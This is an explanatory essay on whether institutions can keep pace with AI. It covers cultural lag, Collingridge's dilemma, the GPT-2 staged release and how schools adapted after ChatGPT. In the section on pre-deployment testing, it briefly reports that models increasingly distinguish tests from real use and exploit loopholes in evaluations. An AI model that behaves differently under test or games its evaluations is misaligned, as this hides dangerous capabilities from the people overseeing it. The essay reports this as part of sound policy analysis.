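# Can policy and ethics experts keep pace with AI, and how can institutions be given time to adapt?

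## Why expert understanding can lag behind AI

AI developers release new systems every few months. Legislatures, courts, schools, hospitals and scientific fields usually take years to change their rules or habits. When a technology changes faster than the institutions meant to govern it, scholars of law and technology call the gap the *pacing problem*. It has become a central worry in AI governance, the field that studies how governments and companies should direct the development and use of AI.

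The question is whether experts in policy, ethics or a particular profession can learn what AI systems do quickly enough to make good decisions about them and, if not, who should give them the time. Most of these systems are *frontier models*, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. A *capability* is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone has discovered it yet.

### The argument for time

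The case for giving institutions more time rests on four premises.

1. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after they have trained it, and users discover others after release.
2. Learning what a capability does in a classroom, a court or a power station takes specialists time, partly because they have to watch people use it.
3. Officials and professionals who decide before that learning has happened decide on poor information.
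4. Officials and professionals who decide later face firms, users and habits that already depend on the technology, so changing course costs more.

If all four hold, an institution can easily go from being too early to act to being too late, with no good moment in between. The company that builds a frontier model usually sets its release date, and so also sets how long everyone else has to prepare. Advocates of more time conclude that companies should not make that choice alone.

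The four premises don't establish that conclusion on their own. They concern what people know and what they could lose, while the conclusion also depends on a view about who may impose risks, or delays, on other people. Someone could accept all four and still think that developers are the best judges of timing, or that the harm from a delay would outweigh what people learned from it. Much of the dispute, though, is about whether the premises are true in the first place and how long the delays are.

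### Cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called this delay *cultural lag*. He distinguished a society's material culture (its houses, machines and raw materials) from what he called its adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material conditions. He hypothesized that material conditions usually change first, and that the old rules persist for a while and do harm.

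Ogburn tried to measure the delay, most carefully for industrial injuries in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue the employer for negligence, which worked tolerably while tools were simple and accidents few. Machine industry multiplied the accidents, and the courts gave employers three strong defences: the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, the worker's own carelessness had contributed, or a fellow worker was at fault. Ogburn used figures on railways, coal, iron and employment to judge that the country needed a compensation scheme by some point between 1850 and 1870. Most states adopted one within a few years of 1915, and he put the lag at about half a century. He projected the accident rates of his own day backwards and estimated that some 300,000 men died in industrial work between 1870 and 1910, though he admitted that nobody knew the true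 earlier rates.

Ignorance explains little of this delay, since American legislators could have copied the compensation scheme Germany had in 1884. Ogburn pointed instead to obstacles such as state legislatures that met only every two years, and to the fact that one class needed the change while the whole society, including the people who would pay, had to approve it. More than a quarter of a century passed after the German law before any American state had a general scheme that stayed in force. This weakens the case for simply asking for more time, which lets an institution learn but does not make it act. Ogburn also warned that many proposed reforms are bad, so in AI policy too, the fact that nobody has adopted a proposal does not prove a lag.

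### The dilemma of control

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained why it is hard to time the control of a technology well. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, sets out his reasoning. While a technology is young, people can control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing shape, and its effects become evident only as people turn it into products, use it at scale and build it into social and economic life. Some of the missing knowledge therefore cannot be gained by studying the technology in advance.

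The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which governments commissioned after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, describes a modern version of Collingridge's dilemma. In this "evidence dilemma", policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Collingridge worried about technology becoming entrenched, and the report adds that hasty rules can become entrenched too.

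People who cite Collingridge often discuss only the dilemma, and Genus and Stirling complain that the literature engages little with the rest of his work. His advice, which did not depend on better prediction, was that societies should prefer decisions they could easily correct. They should keep several technical options open, choose designs that tolerate mistakes, and manage entrenchment as it forms. For example, a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than a system of a few very large units that need specialised infrastructure.

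On this view, delaying a decision tends to make it harder to carry out, and how much harder depends on choices people make early. For example, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can still restrict it next week, but a company that publishes an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gives up that option on the first day.

### The pacing problem and its critics

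The phrase "pacing problem" became established through a project at Arizona State University and the resulting book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). The book brought together lawyers, engineers and ethicists around the claim that science and technology are speeding up while legal institutions are slowing down.

Gary Marchant, the law professor among the three editors, presents evidence of two faults in his chapter. The first is that statutes often assume circumstances won't change. In 1990 the US Congress imposed graduated requirements on states that failed the existing limit for ozone in the air, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, and years of litigation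 and repair followed. The second fault is that lawmakers can be slow to update statutes. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon came to think that at least half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses, but Congress did not update the law until 1996.

These stories are telling, but Marchant himself called such examples anecdotal and acknowledged that scholars dispute how far American rulemaking has stalled. His evidence for technological acceleration is also weaker than it looks, because much of it counts patents, journal articles, transistors and internet hosts. A rise in those numbers does not measure how many new legal decisions are needed.

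In his introduction to the same volume, Andrew Askland warns that if the law waits until a technology has some real impact, the technology may by then be "locked in", so bound up with other technical and economic systems that changing it is difficult or impossible. Lawyers who follow a field from early on also have less to learn later. But he also worries that early scrutiny means judging a new technology by conventions it may soon make obsolete.

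Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, objects to the idea that law is in a race with technology, because most new technology doesn't require the law to change. As she observes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), murder is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Oliver Wendell Holmes made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law about churns.

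*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) sorts the legal problems that some technologies cause into four kinds: a new activity may need a special law, people may be unsure how existing rules apply to it, existing rules may cover too much or too little, or the reason for an old rule may have disappeared. The race metaphor obscures the second kind most. In *Davis v. Davis*, a divorced couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave custody to the woman. An appeal court ordered joint control. The state's supreme court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and settled the dispute by weighing the two parties' interests. Tennessee already had laws on children and on property, but neither body of law fitted the embryos.

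Faster drafting would not have solved this, since no drafter can define a word with every future invention in mind. Bennett Moses therefore puts less faith in "technology-neutral" statutes than in courts, agencies and law reform bodies that keep adjusting the rules. She does not deny that law can be slow, and grants that the race metaphor contains "an important insight". Joshua Fairfield is more confident, arguing in *Runaway Technology* that law is itself a social technology for regulating behaviour as technology changes and can keep up.

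In many cases a court or agency can stretch an existing rule to cover AI, so rapid change in AI does not always require legislators to pass new laws quickly. But stretching a rule also requires learning about AI. A judge who has to decide whether an AI system resembles a product, an adviser or an employee needs to know a good deal about what the system does.

### Three intervals

When people talk about AI "outpacing" institutions, they conflate three periods: the time between model generations, how long specialists need to learn what a model does, and how long an institution needs to decide and act.

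How far expert understanding lags behind AI depends partly on how soon a clearly more capable model replaces the one everybody has just got used to. One measure of progress is the length of the longest programming tasks that an AI agent can complete reliably, based on how long they would take a human programmer. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put this at about half an hour for some tasks, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length at least tripled in a year, during which a leading company may release several models. The measure covers only programming, and the half-hour figure applies only to some tasks. Later systems have gone well past it.

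**Learning what a model does.** The *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises existing research, is a fair example of how long careful expert work takes. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, more than 100 experts contributed, and it appeared a year later. Over roughly the same period, the task length in the programming measure tripled.

The tests that specialists rely on wear out as well. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart. They warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. (Language models drafted most of the study's text, under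 the direction of human researchers who checked and revised it.)

AI researchers themselves struggle to keep their expectations current. Sarma and colleagues cite two surveys, taken a year apart, that asked when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median answer moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. These estimates are somewhat unreliable, since the wording of the question alone can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. Still, if specialists revise their forecasts this much in a year, a judge or a head teacher is unlikely to have a settled view of AI's future.

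The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, but negotiators were still arguing in December 2023 over how it should treat frontier models. One reason, as Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) recounts, was that the original draft dealt with systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI.

These intervals call for different remedies. A developer can lengthen the time between generations by delaying a release. More testers, with better access to the models, shorten the time needed to understand them. Only a change in procedure, such as letting a regulator amend a list of risky uses without a new statute, shortens the time needed to decide. A six-month delay would greatly help testers who need four months, but it would do very little for a deadlocked legislature.

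When specialists take longer to understand a model than developers take to replace it, they publish careful studies of models that many people have stopped using. How much this matters depends on the finding. A study of how often a model misreads X-rays may no longer apply once the model is replaced, while a study of how doctors behave when software sounds confident may hold for years.

### What tests leave out

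The test scores that companies publish with each new model give institutions only a limited shortcut to understanding it, because most of the scores come from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with answers that someone can check. Benchmarks are a narrow kind of *evaluation*, which is any structured test of what an AI system can do, how it fails or how it behaves.

Benchmark tasks tend to be short and include everything the solver needs, so that answers can be checked. Real work seldom meets those conditions. A lawyer, for example, has to notice that the client has asked the wrong question, find the missing document and remember what the other side said earlier. Popular benchmarks also lose value because developers tune their systems towards them and test questions leak into training data, a problem that Sarma and colleagues describe as documented across widely used tests.

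A deeper difficulty is that people infer too much from a test score. Exams work for humans because human abilities tend to go together, so someone who passes a medical exam can surely count the objects in a photograph. Bengio and colleagues call AI abilities "jagged" because they are much less even. In early 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but had trouble counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a system's score on medical questions how well the system will work on its wards. It has to run a slow trial with its own staff and records, which it had hoped to avoid.

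Developers have a head start in learning what a model can do, but their knowledge is also incomplete. Training adjusts an enormous number of numerical parameters to improve the model's outputs, and skills emerge during this process; engineers don't write them individually. Developers have to test the model to find out what it can do, and they cannot test every request with every tool.

Experts also have to keep up with changes made after a model's initial training. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply later, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. A model that fails a task in one set-up may therefore succeed in another without further training.

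*Pre-deployment testing*, in which a developer or an outside body evaluates a model before release, has become less reliable too. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice. The clearest evidence of what developers do not know comes from biology. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. These companies had full access to their systems and strong reasons to want an answer, but still had to decide without one. This is good evidence that capabilities come to light late, though it does not show that outsiders would have judged better. Assessing the risk requires both the company's knowledge of the model and a biosecurity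 specialist's knowledge of what a novice would find hard.

### Slow diffusion, quick attackers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think new AI capabilities will take decades to change how people live and work. Much of the alarm would fade if they were right. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies but were still "normal" in the sense that people and institutions shaped their course.

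Their reasoning depends on separating stages that are often lumped together as "progress". Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and firms turn them into products. People and organisations then decide whether to adopt the products. Many such decisions lead to *diffusion*, the spread of a capability from its first demonstration into wide use. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a startling test result in the first stage can come well before the effects on society, which appear in the last. If that is right, institutions will have time to adapt without having to ask for it.

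Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour policies that build *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm. They argue that drastic measures against a feared superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They present this as a worldview and a median expectation, give no probabilities, and say they cannot be certain.

This is a serious argument, supported by the record of earlier general-purpose technologies. But that record also includes Ogburn's example of injured workers. American industry grew over decades, slowly enough that institutions should have had plenty of time to adapt, yet the law on workplace accidents still lagged by about fifty years.

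Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. People already use AI in healthcare, education and scientific research, though rates of use in these fields also vary widely around the world.

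These numbers do not refute the diffusion thesis. They count a weekly user who asks for a recipe the same as a hospital that has reorganised its admissions around AI, and the thesis is about changes like the hospital's. But they do weaken the inference that slow economic change gives every institution a long warning. Chatbots affect a school as soon as its pupils use them at home, whatever the school has decided to buy. The two sides of this debate also overlap, since Kapoor belonged to the *International AI Safety Report*'s writing group and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers.

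Attackers are the harder exception to slow adoption. Organisations take time to adopt new tools because they have to pay for them, connect them to old systems, train staff and satisfy their lawyers, and because their mistakes are expensive. A criminal group avoids most of these constraints, since nobody audits it, it can tolerate failures, and it needs a tool to work only once. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in real cyberattacks. This evidence comes largely from AI companies' own security analyses and describes AI assisting human attackers. It shows that attackers use AI, but not how much damage the AI adds.

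The defenders are those same slow organisations. A hospital that learns of a flaw in its software has to test a fix and install it on every machine, and an intruder needs only one machine that the staff have not reached. Slow diffusion gives a profession time to adjust to AI at work, but here it means that defensive tools go unused while attackers use what they already have. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when people know a capability is coming and when it is widely available. For a capability that helps intruders, that buffer can run out long before most businesses have adopted any defensive tools.

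## GPT-2 in 2019: releasing a model in stages

In 2019 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, tried to give other people time to adapt. It had trained GPT-2, a language model that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, on text from eight million web pages. On 14 February it announced the model and published a technical paper, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model. It gave the public a version with less than a tenth as many parameters.

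In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. It called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other laboratories could build the same thing, and claimed only that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give AI researchers longer to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the subject publicly again after six months.

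### How the stages worked

The February announcement contained no plan for a series of releases. OpenAI introduced the term *staged release* in May, when it published a second, larger version. The term means publishing a model in steps, so that people can study the effects of one step before the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, describes the whole nine months as one staged process, which makes it sound more planned than it was.

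| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

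The larger versions wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI expected the smaller ones to be less useful to a spammer or propagandist. It could watch what people did with one size before deciding on the next. In May it said it had considered how easily users could get coherent text, how much human help that took, how soon others might publish an equivalent, any signs of misuse, the demand for good uses, and the views of outside experts. It did not say how much of any of these would stop a release.

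Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied GPT-2 as partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed its output, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied what extremists could do with it. The University of Oregon worked on bias and the University of Texas at Austin on detection. Partners who received the model could use it only for approved internal research and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. They also had to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The partner's legal liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was small.

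### What the studies found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain tested whether readers would believe news stories that GPT-2 had written. In their first study, GPT-2 continued the opening of a real *New York Times* article, and the researchers picked the most readable three or four of every twenty attempts. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the two larger models scored around 75%, statistically similar to the real newspaper's score.

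A second study removed the human selection, which made it more like mass-produced disinformation. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and a script stripped out adverts and other debris. Two hundred people per model each read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average scores were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of size. Many readers explained away mistakes because the story as a whole seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written it. (One reader did notice that the United States and North Korea had apparently fought two nuclear wars.)

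The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and in its November announcement OpenAI gave the small increase as a reason for releasing the largest. This evidence was thin, because the models generated every story from the first sentence of one article, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and with only 200 readers per model the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Comparing each model with the one before it also has a weakness, since several small increases can add up to a large one that nobody assesses.

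The Middlebury researchers collected writings from four extremist ideologies: white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. They fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection and generated about 50 texts per copy. Keyword counts and automatic sorting by topic showed that each copy reproduced the vocabulary and themes of its source. The texts sometimes drifted off topic, and one white supremacist text turned into an attack on Christianity. The study showed that someone could produce ideologically consistent propaganda this way, but did not test whether anybody would find it persuasive.

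GPT-2's text turned out to be hard to detect. A simple detector could tell it from human writing 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. By November OpenAI had a better detector that was right about 95% of the time, which is still too low for most uses. If its errors fell evenly on human and machine text, a website that ran it on a million posts by real people would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

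The detection work also showed a limit of staged release. Detectors trained on text from the smaller models did worse on text from the larger ones, so practising on an early release would not have prepared defenders for the last. OpenAI partly addressed this in May by publishing sample texts from all four sizes, including the two it was still withholding.

OpenAI also watched online forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign of anyone building a tool to do it, and the people talking seemed to know little about machine learning. The talk had died down by May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed it to media coverage of the original announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have caused much of the interest it then detected. The company could not track skilled criminal groups or states this way, and it knew that several governments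 had experimented with the model.

### The objections

Many academics did not think the model was dangerous enough to justify delaying its release. One day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that language researchers had reacted largely negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had held it back for publicity. IEEE Spectrum quoted the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton as calling the work "perfectly ordinary".

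Hugh Zhang made the fullest case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a virus does not protect anyone from it, but people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. He concluded that the best defence against a deceptive technology is to make it as widely known as possible, as had happened with Photoshop. He also thought none of OpenAI's published samples was good enough for a malicious user to use directly.

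The Cornell results count against Zhang on this last point, since readers believed much of what GPT-2 wrote even when nobody had picked the best samples. His broader argument is stronger, but it depends on people having time to become sceptical. He accepted that a short delay might sometimes be wise, but objected to one with no end date. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered him by questioning the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

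Critics also said that secrecy hurt research. Academics normally check a result by running the code and then build on it, but most could do neither with the full GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, told MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed countermeasures more than copying, because such models were the best tools for spotting their own output. In OpenAI's experiments, however, the best detector was based on RoBERTa, a publicly available model that does not generate text, and it outperformed one based on a version of GPT-2 of similar size. Still, researchers without the full model could not fine-tune it as a determined abuser would, and fine-tuning made text harder to detect.

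The replications weakened OpenAI's case more. By June, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model as large as the full GPT-2. He acknowledged in his *Addendum* that it was much weaker, scoring 43.8 to GPT-2's 18.7 on a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Matching GPT-2's size was evidently not enough to match its performance, though Leahy thought the faults would be easy to fix. After talking to other researchers, he decided not to publish the model.

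In August, Cohen, Aaron Gokaslan and colleagues published a replication of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* reported results similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Cohen and Gokaslan, both students, had never worked on language models before. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success. OpenAI complained that it could seldom find out how other people's replications were going.

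OpenAI had conceded from the start that others could copy the model, and by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. It argued that the delay still had value as practice. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating some. In November, OpenAI gave the same reason for keeping to its plan, even though other developers had released larger models by then.

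That reply does not address who set the schedule. OpenAI consulted widely, including with members of Congress and the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society body it belonged to. But no outsider could shorten or extend the delay, and the partners who knew most about the risks had signed agreements that let OpenAI block their papers. With Zhang's fixed date, everyone else would at least have known how long they had.

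### What the delay achieved

Over the nine months, researchers made the first careful measurements of how convincing, adaptable and detectable this kind of text was. The delay was responsible for only some of that knowledge, because the partners worked with the larger models under contract and could have done the same studies if OpenAI had released everything in February. The delay did add a chance to act on the results before the full model was public, but no result changed the outcome. OpenAI was reassured by the lack of visible misuse, but for most of the period the public had only the weaker versions, so the lack of misuse could mean either that the model was harmless or that withholding it had worked.

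The last stage gave institutions almost no extra time, because anyone could download the Brown students' model by the end of August, more than two months before OpenAI published its own on 5 November. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) covered OpenAI's release with some mockery. OpenAI had also hoped that the public would use the nine months to learn to trust text a little less. Nobody measured whether that happened, and there is little sign that schools, newspapers or courts used the time to prepare.

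The effect on other developers is easier to see. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of GROVER, their news-writing model, while they studied detection. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, kept some of its models private. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought delaying GPT-2 was not particularly useful because the work was so easy to copy, but she valued the precedent.

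Such precedents were voluntary and did not spread far. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. Shevlane found minor successes but slow progress overall, and found that researchers resisted changing how they shared their work.

Clark later became more cautious about acting on such forecasts. In a 2024 essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he wrote that people who foresee AI risks have a poor record of judging their timing, scale and severity. By then, training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20. He still stood by the 2019 recommendation that governments should systematically track what AI systems can do and how they spread.

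### Release practice since 2019

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering its next models, including GPT-3, through an interface to its own servers. Developers could use the models without downloading them, so OpenAI kept control and could monitor use and cut off customers, which it could not do with GPT-2. After reviewing the first two years of this arrangement, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

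OpenAI came to call its approach *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a system, learning from how people use it, and improving the safeguards. It also applied this approach to ChatGPT. The public's use of the newest system is a large part of the study in iterative deployment, whereas staged release had outsiders study a weaker model while OpenAI held back a stronger one it had already finished.

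In 2025 OpenAI and Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagreed about whether the GPT-2 release had been the start of iterative deployment or a departure from it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributed the caution of 2019 to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden jump, so that the only way to practise was to treat weak systems as if they were dangerous. Brundage, who had helped plan the release, said that nobody had based the decision on such a belief, and that releasing the model in steps and sharing lessons at each one was already iterative deployment (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He worried that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution. OpenAI also softened its text. An earlier version, preserved in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's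 Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called the caution "disproportionate".

The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage, since they discuss spam, fake news and imitators but don't mention a sudden jump to human-level AI. Neither account addresses a weakness of iterative deployment, however. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that it works best when developers release often and change little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would be that similar to one another.

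OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model until August 2025, more than six years after it began releasing GPT-2. Competition was a major reason for its return to open models. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model in January 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", according to Tech Brew (2025).

By 2026 developers were still releasing some models in stages, but they tended to stage access by user group instead of model size. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to cyber defenders first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited number of people inside the company a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited use. The internal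 trial caught problems before the public encountered them, which the 2019 stages could not do because each one put a model online permanently. But outside researchers, who could download the smaller GPT-2 in 2019 and test OpenAI's claims themselves, can learn about an internal trial only from what the company decides to publish.

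## Schools and universities after ChatGPT: adapting without notice

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in the middle of the school year and with no notice to schools. Students now had a free chatbot that could do much of their homework. They could adopt it much faster than their teachers could (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

OpenAI thought that releases like this helped society adapt. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it made the case for iterative deployment on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI argued that if systems improve gradually and the public can use each one, people see the benefits and harms for themselves and can adjust the economy and write regulations while the stakes are still fairly low. In 2025 it still gave society's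 need for time to adapt as a reason for iterative deployment.

Schools are a favourable test of the argument that releasing AI products helps institutions adapt. A bad homework policy does far less damage than a leaked pathogen, millions of students tried ChatGPT, and teachers are trained to find out what somebody has learned. But the developer also has to leave institutions enough time to adapt before the next release, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* objected that OpenAI's reasoning, as written, does not support developing AI as fast as possible.

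### Bans, reversals and a moratorium

New York City's school district, the largest in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in early January 2023 (Klein, 2023, *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools. Should Other Districts Follow?*). Los Angeles and other large districts blocked it too. New York's ban was milder than the headlines suggested, because schools could ask for access to ChatGPT, which was on a list of restricted sites that also included YouTube and Netflix.

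In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the ban. He admitted that the district had been "caught off guard" by ChatGPT, Education Week (2023) reported, and wrote in Chalkbeat, an education news site, that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. In October, less than a year after the ban, the city announced an AI Policy Lab to guide its approach (Klein, 2023, *180 Degree Turn*).

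New York City Public Schools (2026) published written guidance on AI on 24 March 2026, more than three years after it first blocked ChatGPT. The guidance ruled out using AI to grade work, counsel students or monitor behaviour. ABC7 New York's *New York City schools announce AI guidelines for educators, school leaders* reported that families and staff had 45 days to comment before it took effect.

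That comment period ended in early May, and on 2 September the city changed course again. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) announced a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI, from classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade (about age 14). It covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the district's enrolment, with exceptions for disabled students and those still learning English. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reported that Los Angeles stopped AI use on school devices for the school year hours later, and that candidates for Chicago's school board were pledging a three-year moratorium.

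Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Education Week (2026) that New York's latest ban felt like a "knee-jerk reaction", the same phrase critics had used about the 2023 ban. But this time the city chose its own date and said what it would do with the time, rather than reacting to a release date OpenAI had chosen, as it did in 2023.

### Detectors

Many schools and universities hoped they could keep their assignments unchanged and use software to detect cheating. OpenAI released a free detector on 31 January 2023. In OpenAI's own tests, it flagged only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. A teacher who ran it on thirty essays that students had written themselves could expect it to wrongly flag two or three. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because it was too inaccurate.

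OpenAI had good reason to expect this after its trouble detecting GPT-2's text. Universities had to work out for themselves how many honest students a detector with a small error rate would wrongly flag. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off the detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, in August 2023. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so even the 1% error rate that Turnitin advertised would have meant about 750 false accusations. Students were still worried about such accusations in 2025, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026).

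### Training and policy, year by year

Surveys by RAND and the newspaper Education Week track American schools through most of this period. RAND's baseline report, *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*, found that 18% of teachers used AI for teaching in autumn 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. *Teachers slow to embrace AI*, a summary from California's association of school boards (CSBA), reports that only 5% of districts had a policy on students' use. Education Week (2025) gives RAND's later figures on training, and Education Week (2026) continues the newspaper's own polls of teachers.

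| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Districts that had trained teachers on AI | 23% (autumn) | 48% (autumn) | Nearly 75% planned to by autumn | No figure |
| Teachers with no AI training | No figure | 70% (spring), almost 60% (October) | 50% (autumn) | 42% (winter) |
| Policy or guidance on AI | 5% of districts had a student policy (autumn) | 18% of principals reported guidance (2023–24) | 45% of principals reported policies (spring) | About half of schools had a policy |

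The last row shows only a rough trend, because the surveys asked different people different questions. Its middle figures come from *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* (Kaufman, Woo and colleagues) and from eSchool News. The 2026 figure is from Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026).

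The planned figure for 2025 may be too high. In autumn 2023, 60% of districts expected to have trained teachers by the following summer, but by autumn 2024 only 48% said they had. RAND surveyed about 200 districts the first time and 300 the second, so some of the shortfall may be due to chance. A district can also say it has trained teachers when many of them have had no training, which may be why half of teachers still reported none in autumn 2025.

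Schools' use of generative AI grew faster than their training and written policies. A survey of more than 1,200 principals, summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, found that the share of schools where teachers used generative AI rose from 6% in 2022 to 90% in 2025. By then, only 64% of schools had been offered any training, and most principals reported no written policy. Students were using it too. RAND's *Supporting Responsible AI Use in Schools* reports that 54% were using AI for school by 2025, and a more recent Stanford figure is four in five students.

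Even where a school has an AI policy, it may give teachers little guidance. In the Stanford figures, only 6% of teachers called their school's policy clear. *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of 2,069 teachers in February and March 2026, in which 82% said they had received no formal guidance on using AI in their own work and 34% said they had received no guidance of any kind.

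The averages also hide a gap between rich and poor districts. In autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones, according to K-12 Dive.

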